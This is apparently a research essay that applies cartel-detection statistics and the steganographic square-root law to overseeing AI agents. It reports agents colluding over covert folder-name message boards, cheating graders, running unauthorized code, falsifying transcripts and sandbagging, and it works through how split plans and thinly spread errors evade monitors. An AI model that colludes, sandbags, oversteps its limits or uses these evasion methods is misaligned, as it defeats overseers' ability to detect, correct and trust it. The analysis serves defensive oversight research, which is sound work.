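### Winning bids with nobody close behind

Another screen looks for close contests that should have happened but didn't. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2018), in *Data Driven Regulation*, studied about 90,000 auctions for public works held by a Japanese ministry between 2001 and 2006. For each bid they calculated

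Δ = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / r,

where r is the reserve price, the most the buyer will accept. Δ is negative for the winner and positive for the losers, and a close contest puts it near zero. The median auction had ten bidders, so close contests should have been common. Instead, there were strikingly few values near zero, because winning bids tended to stand apart from the rest.

This is more than an odd pattern, because honest bidders would lose money by producing it. Let c be a firm's cost and D(b) its chance of winning with a bid of b, so that its expected profit is (b − c)D(b). If b is the firm's best choice, no higher bid b′ can do better:

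(b − c)D(b) ≥ (b′ − c)D(b′).

Rearranging gives

bD(b) − b′D(b′) ≥ c[D(b) − D(b′)] ≥ 0.

The right-hand side can't be negative, because costs aren't negative and a higher bid can't win more often. So the firm's expected revenue, bD(b), can't rise when it raises its bid. A small percentage increase in the bid must therefore reduce the chance of winning by at least about the same percentage.

Suppose a firm enters 1,000 auctions and wins 200. If it had raised all its bids by 2%, it should have won at most 196. But if no rival was ever within 2% of its winning bids, it would still have won all 200 and earned 2% more on each. An honest firm can easily misjudge one auction this way, but it should not keep doing so over thousands.

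The argument works without cost data and regardless of what the firms know about one another. It assumes that a firm's beliefs are right on average and that an honest firm's bid today doesn't affect its later profits. Chassang and colleagues use this reasoning to build what they call safe tests, which competitive firms are nearly certain to pass given enough data.

The pattern was also associated with known cartels. Japan's competition authority investigated four industries in the data, and in three of them the gap disappeared after the investigation began. In the fourth, prestressed concrete, the firms at first denied the charges and went on colluding for a while. The gap also nearly vanished among bids below 80% of the reserve price, so rounding is an unlikely explanation.

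It is less clear why cartels leave such a gap, and Chassang and colleagues think existing theories explain it poorly. Imhof draws a practical reason from Swiss cases, where witnesses described deliberate gaps of 3–5%: buyers also consider quality and timing, so they might choose a runner-up whose price is almost as low.

### From bids to episodes

Researchers have begun to apply parts of this approach to AI agents, but nobody seems to have tried the full set of screens on agents that spread harm over many episodes. The mapping below therefore rests on analogy, and no test has confirmed it.

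| In procurement | In the oversight of agents |
|---|---|
| A tender | An episode |
| A bid | A measured result, such as an error, a score or a running time |
| A firm's costs | The difficulty of the task |
| Firms nobody suspects | Similar tasks that give the model no reason to do badly |
| A cover bid | Work that only looks like an honest attempt |
| A convicted cartel | A confirmed case of sabotage |

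The most natural use is against diffuse sandbagging. Suppose a model makes serious errors on 6% of 2,000 safety research tasks and on 4% of 2,000 matched tasks from other work. That is 120 errors against 80. If the true rate were 5% for both kinds of task, the difference between the two measured rates would have a standard error of

√(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)) = 0.69 percentage points.

The actual difference of 2 points is about 2.9 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference at least that large in fewer than one in 200 comparisons. A reviewer could read all 120 faulty episodes and find nothing suspicious in any of them.

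Porter and Zona's idea can sharpen this comparison. Honest errors should become more common as tasks get harder, just as honest bids rise with costs. Suppose the model fails 2% of the easier half of the ordinary tasks and 6% of the harder half, but 6% of both halves of the safety tasks. All the extra failures are then on the easier safety tasks, where the model fails 60 instead of 20, a difference of about 4.6 standard errors. This pattern is also harder to explain innocently, because the model does no worse than usual on the harder safety tasks.

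The missing-bids argument relies on knowing what an honest firm wants. The equivalent assumption for AI is that an honest agent tries to do each task as well as it can. If an agent has already found a better answer and submits a worse one, the task's difficulty can't explain the choice. Across many runs, an overseer could also check whether scores cluster just below a level that would trigger restrictions on the model, with hardly any just above it.

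Two studies of sandbagging also use statistics. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) develops a test that uses a series of scores to distinguish deliberate underperformance from incompetence, without access to the model's weights. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trains models to underperform unless the prompt contains a password, and another team tries to identify them. To qualify, a model must score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with the password than without it, and the difference must be statistically significant over 100 samples.

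The researchers check this with McNemar's test, which compares two attempts at the same tasks and uses only the tasks where the results differ. If 14 tasks succeed only with the password and 4 only without it, the test statistic is (14 − 4)²/(14 + 4) = 5.6, above the 3.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. Each task is compared with itself, so nobody has to match tasks by difficulty. An overseer wouldn't know a real model's password, or whether it had one, but could give the model the same task twice, once described as safety research and once as ordinary work. That would reveal sandbagging only if the model responds to the description.

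### Honest copies are not independent

The independence test is less reliable for AI agents because instances of one model share the same weights. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*. They gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts and had the resulting 60 agents bid in simulated auctions in which the highest bid won. As Bajari and Ye did with firms, they removed the part of each bid that public information could explain and checked whether the remainders were correlated.

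With the most thorough controls, the average correlation between agents that had not communicated was 0.053 if they were based on the same model and 0.0001 if they were based on different ones. A correlation of 0.053 would be hard to distinguish from chance in the 200 rounds that each pair played, but over 10,000 rounds it would be about five standard errors from zero. A screen that tests for complete independence would then flag honest agents simply because they are based on the same model.

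Shared weights also make the comparison of error rates less certain. Suppose the 2,000 safety tasks and the 2,000 ordinary tasks each consist of 100 groups of 20 similar tasks, and that errors within a group have a correlation of 0.1, because a model that misunderstands one task tends to misunderstand others like it. This multiplies the variance of each error rate by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The difference in the worked example is then 1.7 standard errors instead of 2.9, which is no longer strong evidence.

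An overseer could measure how strongly honest copies correlate and look for anything above that level, but the honest level may vary widely. Xu and colleagues found such variation among bidders in a cryptocurrency auction, where many honest pairs were so strongly correlated that a screen would need a very high threshold to avoid flagging them, however much data it had. More randomness in a model's output weakens the correlation. In their experiment, it fell from 0.070 at the lowest randomness setting to about zero at the highest, though the added randomness could also make an agent's work worse.

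Their study also gives a reason to screen agents jointly. Suppose two bidders each choose a random price between 0 and 1. If they choose independently, the higher bid averages 2/3. If they always choose the same number, it averages 1/2, and the seller loses a quarter of the income. Each bidder's own bids have the same distribution in both cases, so no test of one bidder alone can tell the cases apart, however much data it uses. Azarafrooz's experiments on tacit coordination also support joint screening.

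### Matching tasks and finding confirmed cases

A fair comparison needs a good measure of difficulty. Procurement researchers can use distances, backlogs and engineers' estimates. An overseer of AI agents has rougher measures, such as the time a person would need, the size of the program or the error rate of another model. If safety tasks are harder and even honest work on them would have a 5% error rate, that accounts for half of the 2-point difference in the worked example, and the remaining point is about 1.5 standard errors.

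Leaving out a relevant measure can also make unrelated agents look connected. When Xu and colleagues controlled for only two of the six public features of each auction, the correlation between different models rose from almost nothing to 0.023. A second model used to measure difficulty may fail for the same reasons as the first, or may be sandbagging too.

The machine-learning screens also need confirmed cases to learn from. The Swiss researchers had nearly 600 rigged tenders from two cartels, plus those from Ticino. For AI agents, the only cases of split plans are staged, such as models that researchers have trained to misbehave. A screen that learns from staged cases may fail on real ones, much as Imhof and colleagues' model failed on the milk market. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes its password-locked models as an imperfect proxy.

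Investigators would also have to follow up when a screen flags something. In Harrington's account, the next stage is verification, which tries to rule out innocent explanations. Even then, US courts generally want some evidence that the firms coordinated. Cartels often leave such evidence because they have to communicate. The See-Gaster firms, for instance, passed around a table of future contracts and put stars next to the ones they wanted. Instances of a model that act alike because they share weights may leave no such evidence. Their written reasoning might help, but *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that monitoring it can't detect collusion between pricing agents.

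An overseer can run experiments that no competition authority could. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that high prices alone don't establish collusion, because agents may have misread their market. In a cartel, if one member undercuts the others, they respond with price cuts that make undercutting unprofitable. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents matched each other's prices to the penny. A variance screen would flag those prices because their coefficient of variation is zero, but it couldn't show why they matched. An overseer could restart the game from a saved point, make one agent charge less, and see whether the others punish it.

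## The view that prevention and self-reporting matter more than detection

A screen for collusion can point to a suspicious group of firms, but a cartel member can hand over the names, the dates and the table of contracts. A buyer can also redesign the tender to make collusion harder. Applied to AI agents, these two ideas suggest that oversight should rely less on reading records. On this view, developers should remove what a split plan needs and make it easy for a participant to report the plan.

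The case for this view starts from the claim that many safety properties of single agents don't carry over to the groups they form. Anderson makes this claim in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, and cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond in which each agent accepts correction from people but the group as a whole does not. A group can also have abilities that none of its members has.

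If so, a company could test every agent thoroughly and still end up with an unsafe group. Anderson objects that current monitors judge agents individually, but doesn't conclude that monitoring is hopeless. Having a monitor read related episodes together would fix part of the problem. Sun and colleagues' experiments support prevention more strongly, because no monitoring policy worked well when the requests were ordinary and nothing connected them. In that situation, a provider can still try to make the plan harder to carry out.

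### Taking away what a split plan needs

An agent can continue its own plan only if some information outlasts the episode. The operator can prevent this by clearing the agent's files after each task, or limit it by letting the agent read notes only from the same project. The file-server agent that left itself a note would then find nothing weeks later. A plan involving several agents needs a place where one can write and the others can read. OpenAI reports that its agents built their first message board without exploiting any flaw, using the shared package-server password it had given them. Separate passwords and separate storage would have blocked that channel.

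Public information can also help a group coordinate. According to the OECD's *Summary of the workshop on cartel screening in the digital era* (2018), the economist Porter warned that available price data can strengthen a cartel, because members quickly see when one of them undercuts the others. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game had such a public price list. But limits on memory and channels would not stop a person who remembers the plan, or instances that act alike because their reasoning is similar.

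Some memory has to remain, but the operator can track where the data in it came from. The system labels each file, database row or scheduled job with the episode that wrote it, and keeps the label when another episode copies the data. It can then ask a person before an agent acts on instructions from an unknown source. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face improvised something similar after one of them accidentally posted under another's name. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys and sent 429 signed messages by July 13, though one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. An operator would have to store the labels where agents can't edit them, since the agents in that attack also learned to falsify their transcripts.

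Verified identities make it harder for one person to use many accounts. If every account required a passport or a company registration, opening 24,000 fraudulent ones would cost far more. The provider could also keep each customer's requests grouped over time, which Sun and colleagues found necessary for a useful defense. But honest customers would lose their anonymity, and an attacker could still do part of the work with another provider.

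Many plans also depend on one step that does the damage, such as copying a model's weights or adding code to a live system. Requiring approval for that step works even if the earlier steps looked harmless. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to its model weights and limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. People also review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases. OpenAI offers a mode in which a second model examines an agent's riskier actions before they run, then blocks them or asks the user.

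A reviewer who sees one code change at a time can still miss a flaw spread over several. Anthropic's automatic tests of security rules look more useful. If two machines should never exchange traffic, a test checks that they can't, and it will fail whether one change opened the connection or ten did. But somebody has to think of the rule first. And no approval step would stop the ransom scheme, because the damage happens on the victim's machine, outside the provider's control.

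### Limiting what combined answers reveal

People who split a plan often want knowledge rather than actions. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, study how a provider could limit what such a person learns from all the answers together. They measure a leak by the change in the person's confidence in the forbidden answer. If that confidence rises from p₀ to p₁, the leak is

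p₁ log(p₁ / p₀).

A rise from 10% to 90% counts as a leak of 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.02 because the person still has little reason to believe the answer.

In the experiment, small models tried to answer multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, and they could question a larger model protected by a safety filter. Splitting the dangerous question into innocent-looking ones leaked more on average than a standard jailbreak, which tries to trick the larger model into answering directly. With one of the two attacking models, the average leak on biology was 0.95 for splitting and 0.43 for the jailbreak. Splitting also triggered the filter less, with 0.34 flags per attack compared with 1.15. Splitting's higher leakage was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

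The defense they propose gives the real answer with probability t and an empty answer otherwise. Let L be the largest leak to expect from any single answer, and ε the leak that the provider will accept per answer. Then

t = min(ε / L, 1).

Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers in separate conversations leak at most kε, plus a term for dependence between the answers, which is zero in simple cases. To keep the total below E, the provider must set ε = E/k. The chance of a real answer is then t = E/(kL), capped at 1. With invented values of E = 0.5 and L = 0.1, the provider can answer every question if it allows each person 5, but only 10% of questions if it allows 50, and 1% if it allows 500.

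Honest users are affected too, and if an empty answer is worthless to them, they receive only a fraction t of the model's usual value. A better design can't avoid the problem entirely, because Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit for every defense that caps leaks in this way. An honest user can learn at most ε from an answer, plus one term that depends on how far the user's question differs from the dangerous one and another that depends on how much the answer steers an attacker towards harmless conclusions. A vaccine researcher who needs the same fact as an attacker may therefore learn very little.

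The result also shows why identities matter, since a person with ten unlinked accounts gets ten allowances. L is hard to estimate because it depends on what the attacker already knows. The proof assumes that the defense can't see earlier conversations. A provider that kept a running total for each customer could answer freely at first and become stricter later, but that means combining evidence across episodes, as a cross-episode monitor does.

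### Would anyone notice a spreading plan?

Anthropic argued in April 2026 that somebody would probably notice a complex plan spreading to hundreds of its staff's agents over a few days, because monitors or employees read much of the text the agents exchange. To coordinate, one instance would have to send the others a series of steps and some signals for carrying them out. Even the first attempt is risky, because the message may reveal the attempt without persuading enough instances to join. Anthropic applies the argument only to deployments with similar safeguards and says it limits risk mainly from attacks that take days or do recoverable damage.

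Three months later, far more than a few hundred of OpenAI's agents were sharing plans, but under different conditions.

| | Anthropic's argument in April | OpenAI's agents in July |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Staff using agents for their work | Hacking tests with reduced safeguards |
| Channel | Code and messages that monitors or employees read | Folder names on a package server |
| Monitoring | Automated review of most agent work | Reasoning monitors not running on these tests |
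| First message | Likely to fail or be noticed | 53 agents posting within three hours |
| Speed | A few days | About half a day from the first leak of Hugging Face's files to running commands on its servers |

The July attack doesn't refute the argument, which did not cover tests like these. The agents also wrote mostly in abbreviated but readable English, as Anthropic would have expected. But the attack weakens two parts of the reasoning. The first message on the new board spread almost at once, and the group acted faster than a person who happened to notice might have responded. However, the agents who found the board may have been unusually easy to recruit, because many were stuck on impossible tasks and already looking for a way to cheat. Agents busy with ordinary work might have ignored the message.

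### Shared files and rebuilt channels

Closing channels makes some work harder, because agents often need shared files. Agents writing one program together, for example, have to see each other's code. OpenAI trains its models to delegate tasks and exchange information through an official tool, which lets them work faster. It believes this training also led them to improvise channels when they lacked the tool. Supporters of prevention can reply that each job needs only certain channels. OpenAI intended the agents in its hacking tests to work alone, so stricter isolation would have removed little of use except a convenient way to install software.

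Agents may also rebuild what staff close. About two days after OpenAI's agents lost their first message board, they set up two replacements on the same day, because the agent that started the main one didn't know that others had already found another way to exchange messages through the server. Anderson worries that clearing such boards favors the most persistent groups, so the groups that survive will tend to be more covert and more ambitious.

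But OpenAI had blocked particular routes while leaving the agents a shared server they could write to. On July 20 it disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and it later removed the server from that research environment. Strict limits also make attempts to get around them easier to notice, because an agent working alone has no legitimate reason to hide messages in folder names.

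It may be easier to remove the agents' reason for seeking a channel. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 22% of the test that OpenAI's models had never solved. The agents' instructions matter too. In an OpenAI measurement on the same hacking test, a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. OpenAI designed this measurement after the attack to look for a known behavior, so the drop may be smaller for misbehavior that nobody has anticipated.

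### Leniency for the first to confess

Some plans will get past any set of barriers. Authorities have long relied on cartel members to reveal their cartels. Under a leniency program, the first member to confess escapes the fine, while later ones get a smaller reduction or none.

A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose a firm expects a further profit of V if the cartel survives and a fine of F if the authority uncovers it, which happens with probability q. Staying silent is worth (1 − q)V − qF on average. Without leniency, a confession costs F for certain, so silence is always better. If the first to confess pays nothing, confession is better when

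q > V / (V + F).

With V at 2 million francs and F at 8 million, the firm should confess once it thinks the chance of discovery is above 20%. That chance includes the possibility that another member confesses first, so each firm has more reason to confess when it trusts the others less.

Officials' accounts, though not a count of cases, suggest that competition authorities have relied mainly on confessions and other inside information, with statistical screens as a supplement. A representative of the Swiss Competition Commission told the OECD workshop that the commission generally needed inside information to open a bid-rigging case. It started a screening project in 2008 to reduce this dependence, but did not obtain the data until 2011 or open an investigation until 2013. Also in 2013, an OECD discussion concluded that authorities should consider adding active searches to their leniency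 programs.

The Swiss representative also said that firms usually applied for leniency after an investigation had opened. This fits the calculation, because an investigation raises q. Porter described the same sequence at the workshop, with suspicious bids justifying an investigation that may then lead a firm to confess. Leniency therefore seems to work best when firms already fear detection, which is a problem for anyone who wants self-reporting to replace detection.

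### How an AI agent could report

Wijk and colleagues found no agent in the July incident that alerted a person. A search of about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some agents thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were in charge.

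A few agents resisted the others. When one asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another objected, and the first dropped the idea. OpenAI reports that some agents took destructive actions to stop a transfer of private data. Anderson, writing the same day, knew of no agent that had tried to report or stop the group. Anderson suggests that the agents that found the board were mostly misbehaving already, so they had less reason to object.

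A reporting tool would be an easy way to remove one obstacle. Every agent could have a command for contacting a member of staff, along with instructions that reporting is part of its job. Large campaigns would be especially likely to be reported. If each agent had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 97% for a campaign of 700 agents, but only 1% for a plan involving two. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because copies that read the same messages may all decide the same way.

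Rewards are harder to design. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent given an impossible test could earn a reward by reporting the problem, so it would gain less from cheating. Developers could also reward reports about other agents, but they would have to confirm each one to avoid encouraging false accusations. Leniency is also hard to copy. An authority can fine every firm except the one that confessed, but instances of a model share weights, so a developer can't retrain the others without also retraining the one that reported them.

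Another option is to have a monitor outside the group do the reporting. Anderson recommends using a different model from the one being monitored, ideally from a different family, because whatever misleads an agent may also mislead a monitor that resembles it. Xu and colleagues' auction experiment offers indirect support, since unexplained correlations in bids appeared mainly between agents based on the same model. However, a company may hesitate to show confidential transcripts to a competitor's model. Anderson also warns that if developers penalize agents for whatever a monitor catches, the agents may learn to hide the behavior or collude with the monitor.

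Anthropic has tested whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook bad behavior by another instance of itself. It saw nothing concerning, but the tests were small, relied largely on automatic grading and were probably not very realistic. Its researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and behavioral tests, and found few important cases that the reviewing models had missed. These results are mildly reassuring about monitors from the same family, but they are weaker evidence about whether an agent would report instances it was already working with.

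### Loyalty among copies

An instance may have no reason to report its copies, since it pays no fine and its run ends with its task. The July agents often put the group first. One still had a very large budget but agreed to end its run for an experiment after others urged it to sacrifice itself. A leniency program would do little against a cartel whose members behaved like this.

But this loyalty may depend more on shared goals than on shared weights. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system analyze the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, though they did not have time to check the results closely. It found that 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Anderson also describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude agents conflicting goals in a shared codebase. The agents tried to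 shut each other down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware.

An instance with the separate goal of protecting the system might therefore be willing to report the others. It would also have to keep that goal while reading their messages. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI is now building training exercises to teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

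## How thinly a plan can be spread before pooled evidence fails

Supporters of pooling expect many slightly suspicious episodes to add up to evidence an overseer can detect. That depends on how suspicious each episode looks and how well the overseer can separate these episodes from everyone else's work.

### Adding up suspicion scores

Suppose a monitor gives every episode a suspicion score, scaled so that innocent episodes average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A harmful plan has k pieces, and each raises its episode's score by d on average. The total shift is H = kd.

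If the overseer knows which k episodes belong together, they can add those scores. The plan raises the sum by H. Variances of independent scores add, so chance alone gives the sum a standard deviation of √k. The signal, meaning the shift measured in standard deviations, is therefore

H / √k = d√k.

If the plan's pieces are scattered among N episodes and nothing connects the pieces, the overseer can only add all N scores. The plan still raises the sum by H, but the sum's standard deviation is now √N, so the signal falls to H / √N.

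If H = 12 and k = 16, each piece shifts its score by 0.75. The signal is 12/4 = 3 when the pieces are linked and 12/40 = 0.3 when they are unlinked among 1,600 episodes. With a threshold that flags 1% of innocent sums, the overseer would catch the linked plan 75% of the time and the unlinked one 2% of the time. If the overseer instead judged the 16 episodes separately, with the same 1% false-alarm rate for the whole group, it would catch the plan about 10% of the time.

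The next table keeps H at 12 and varies the number of pieces.

| Pieces (k) | Shift per piece (d) | Signal if linked | Recall if linked | Signal if unlinked among 1,600 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 3.00 | 6.0 | over 99.9% | 0.3 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 75% | 0.3 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 1.5 | 20% | 0.3 |
| 144 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 9% | 0.3 |

If the total is fixed, splitting the plan more finely helps the agent against an overseer who can link the pieces, but not against one who adds up everything, because H / √N does not depend on k. Linking the pieces multiplies the signal by √(N/k), which is 10 in the example.

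To get this benefit, the overseer has to link episodes by something other than their scores, such as a shared account, file name or address. Picking out the most suspicious episodes doesn't work. Among 1,600 innocent episodes, the 16 highest scores would average about 2.7, which gives a pooled signal of more than 10, compared with 3 for the real plan.

The links between a plan's episodes are often incomplete. If a group of n episodes contains a share q of the plan's pieces, the signal is qH / √n, where H is the total evidence from all the pieces. With H = 12, a group of 36 episodes that includes 12 of the 16 pieces has a signal of 9/6 = 1.5, half the signal of a group containing only the 16 pieces. The overseer may also have to check many groups. With 100 accounts of 16 episodes each, keeping the chance of any false alarm at 1% raises the threshold from 2.3 to 3.7 standard deviations, and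 recall for a perfectly linked plan drops from 75% to 24%.

### Where the assumptions fail

The most doubtful assumption is that the total is fixed. Some steps, such as opening a password store, can't be divided. If that step alone shifts a score by 3, a per-episode monitor has a signal of 3 however finely the rest of the plan is split. Each piece may also add some minimum suspicion. If every piece adds at least 0.75, splitting the plan into 64 pieces instead of 16 raises the minimum linked signal from 3 to 6, which makes the plan easier to detect.

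The total evidence can also shrink as a plan is split more finely, because a small enough request may not look odd, leaving nothing to add up. Hu and Wang (2026) proved in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* that a monitor reading single pieces gains no evidence if those pieces are indistinguishable from benign traffic, so any evidence must lie in the combination.

Adding scores ignores such combinations. Someone who reads the ransom script and the web page together, and notices that they share a key file, learns more than the two scores convey. The formula's limit therefore applies to monitors that sum scores, but not to monitors that read linked episodes.

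Correlation between scores also weakens the evidence, as it did in the comparison of error rates. If each pair of the 16 linked scores has a correlation of 0.1, the signal falls from 3 to 1.9.

The calculation also requires a known baseline, and errors in that baseline matter more as more episodes are pooled. If the overseer underestimates the normal score by b standard deviations, pooling n innocent episodes produces a false signal of b√n. An error of 0.05 gives a false signal of 0.2 over 16 episodes but 2 over 1,600. In the unlinked example, an error of 0.0075 would produce the same total excess as the whole plan. Linking episodes reduces this problem, but a linked group's baseline can differ from the average. For example, a security firm whose ordinary work scores 0.75 standard deviations above average would look just like the plan.

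### The square root law

Researchers in steganography, the practice of concealing a message in something innocent such as a digital photograph, have worked on the same problem for two decades. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker (2007) asked how someone should spread a message over many photographs, and how an investigator should combine weak evidence from all of them.

His model has N photographs of equal capacity. The hider picks a random fraction r of them and fills a proportion p of each with data, so the hidden data takes up B = rp of the total capacity. A detector estimates how full each photograph is. Ker assumes that hidden data shifts the distribution of these estimates by p without changing its shape, just as each piece of a plan shifts its score by d in the calculation above.

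He analyzed three ways to pool the estimates: counting how many are positive, averaging them, and running a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the data fit with and without hidden content. To keep the risk of detection constant, the hider must reduce B in proportion to 1/√N. The total hidden amount, which is proportional to BN, can then grow only as √N, a result known as the square root law.

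The law gives some support to Anthropic's argument that large-scale sandbagging would be noticeable. Suppose honest work has a 5% error rate. The number of errors would then have a standard deviation of about 22 over 10,000 tasks and about 218 over a million. To stay within one standard deviation of the expected number, a model could add about 22 deliberate errors in the first case and 218 in the second. A hundred times as much work would hide only ten times as many errors, so the share of sabotaged tasks would have to fall.

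The averaging test follows the law only if extreme estimates are rare enough. Ker measures how rare they are with a tail index ν, where the chance of an estimate larger than x falls roughly as x^(−ν). The safe total grows as √N when ν is above 2, but faster, as N^(1/ν), when ν is between 1 and 2. His image detector had an index of 1.61, so a hundredfold increase in photographs would let the hider conceal about 17 times as much instead of 10 times. A monitor that occasionally gives innocent episodes extremely high scores would have the same weakness.

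Ker also found that whether the hider should spread a message thinly depends on the detection test. Against the counting test, the hider should fill as few photographs as possible, because the test does not use the size of each estimate. Averaging detects concentrated and spread messages equally well. Against the likelihood-ratio test, concentrating is better for larger messages and spreading is better for very small ones, and intermediate strategies offer no advantage.

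In later lecture slides, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010), Ker states a version of the law that covers every possible detector. The cover consists of n independent random bits, and hiding m bits of data changes the chance that a bit is 1. As n grows, an arbitrarily accurate detector exists if m grows faster than √n, but every detector becomes arbitrarily unreliable if m grows more slowly. The law also requires the hiding places to be unpredictable, so the secret key that selects them must grow at least in proportion to m. Otherwise, a detector can exploit the small set of possible patterns. A regular pattern in the timing or content of a split plan would similarly help the overseer link its episodes.

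In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) extended the result to covers in which neighboring elements depend on one another. All these results assume that the hider imitates the innocent distribution imperfectly. A hider who reproduces it exactly can conceal an amount proportional to n, but Filler and colleagues think exact reproduction unlikely for anything as complex as digital media, because neither the hider nor the detector knows the source perfectly. In *The square root law of steganography*, Ker (2017) distinguishes the law as a theorem from the law as a rule of thumb, and regards the latter as a robust guide. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) is more cautious, because other reasonable models of steganography allow the hidden amount to grow in proportion to n.

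Recent experiments also depart from the square root. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) reports earlier work in which the safe amount grew as about n^0.85, for sets of up to 16,000 images. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in images lets the hider conceal 50 times as much. The hider in those tests had the same detector as the investigator and used it to choose images. Some images barely changed the detector's output even when full, so they could carry data at almost no risk. When the two sides had different detectors, the exponent generally fell, whichever side had the better one. For an AI agent, the equivalent of those low-risk images would be a type of task in which harmful work adds almost nothing to the monitor's score.

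The square root law also weakens when the overseer is unsure of the honest error rate. If the overseer knows that rate only to within half a percentage point, a model could hide about 50 errors in 10,000 tasks and 5,000 in a million, so the number it can safely hide grows in proportion to the number of tasks. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) describes a similar effect in radio, where a sender can exceed the square root limit when the watcher is unsure of the background noise.

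The law fits additive harms much better than stepwise ones. Ker's hider can divide a message freely, and every hidden bit is worth the same. The ransom scheme, by contrast, needs only a script and a page, however many conversations the provider handles. Its total shift H therefore stays the same as the number of conversations N grows, and the signal from unlinked conversations, H / √N, shrinks towards zero.

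### A few weak signals among many

Adding every score is a crude way to look for rare pieces, because nearly all of the sum comes from innocent episodes. An overseer can instead check whether unusually many episodes have fairly high scores. The statistician John Tukey illustrated this in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would have produced an average of 12.5. Tukey called comparing these two counts "higher criticism".

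Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, made the comparison at many significance levels instead of one. For each episode, the overseer calculates a p-value, the chance that an innocent episode would score at least as high. After sorting the p-values from smallest to largest, the overseer computes

HC = max √n [i/n − p₍ᵢ₎] / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)),

where p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest and the maximum covers a chosen fraction of the smallest values. Each term measures how far the number of high scores exceeds what chance would produce.

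Their model has n independent scores. Innocent ones follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fraction ε have mean μ instead. They write ε = n^(−β), with β between ½ and 1, and μ = √(2r log n), with r between 0 and 1. A higher β means rarer pieces, and a higher r means stronger ones. The boundary between possible and impossible detection is

ρ(β) = β − ½ for ½ < β ≤ ¾,

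ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for ¾ < β < 1.

As n grows, the best test's errors vanish if r is above ρ(β), while every test fails if r is below it. Higher criticism succeeds whenever r is above ρ(β), and it doesn't require estimates of how rare or how strong the pieces are. Checking only the highest score works equally well when β is at least ¾, which for a million episodes means about 32 pieces or fewer.

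In the running example, 16 pieces among 1,600 episodes correspond to β = 0.62. At that β, the boundary requires a shift of about 1.35 per piece, but the plan's shift is only 0.75. The formula describes very large samples, so 1.35 is approximate, but it suggests that even a better unlinked test would not detect the plan.

Higher criticism can still improve on adding scores when the pieces are stronger. Donoho and Jin simulated a case with a million scores, 1,000 of them shifted by 2.04. Adding all the scores gives a signal of 2.0 standard deviations. The most informative threshold is twice the shift, or about 4.07. Roughly 23 scores would exceed that threshold by chance, and the shifted ones add about 21 more, an excess of 4.3 standard deviations. The overseer would have good evidence that something was wrong, but about half the episodes above the threshold would be innocent.

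Close to the boundary, the method needs enormous samples. With β = ½ and r = 0.05, Donoho and Jin calculate an expected signal of 1.64 for a million scores and 2.29 for ten billion. With ten billion scores, the statistic reaches about 2.5 by chance, so even that many would not be enough for reliable detection.

Some of the conditions are hard to meet with AI agents. Higher criticism requires knowing the distribution of innocent scores in advance, including the far tail, where a provider has the least data. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) develops alternatives for when this distribution is unknown, but *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) notes that these still assume it is symmetric. Innocent scores probably aren't symmetric, since most honest tasks look plainly innocent and a few look alarming. The 2014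 review also reports that the boundary moves if harmful scores vary more or less than innocent ones. Monitors may produce several scores per episode, and *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) says it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to remain optimal in that case.

### Comparing the theory with experiments

Brown and colleagues' results at 10 and 100 times background traffic allow a rough check. If we assume that harmful and innocent cases both follow normal distributions, we can convert each pair of recall and false-positive rates into a separation between the two distributions, measured in standard deviations.

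| Monitor | Separation at 10 times | Separation at 100 times |
|---|---:|---:|
| Per-episode | 2.6 | 2.3–2.4 |
| Cross-episode | 2.9–3.0 | 2.6–2.75 |

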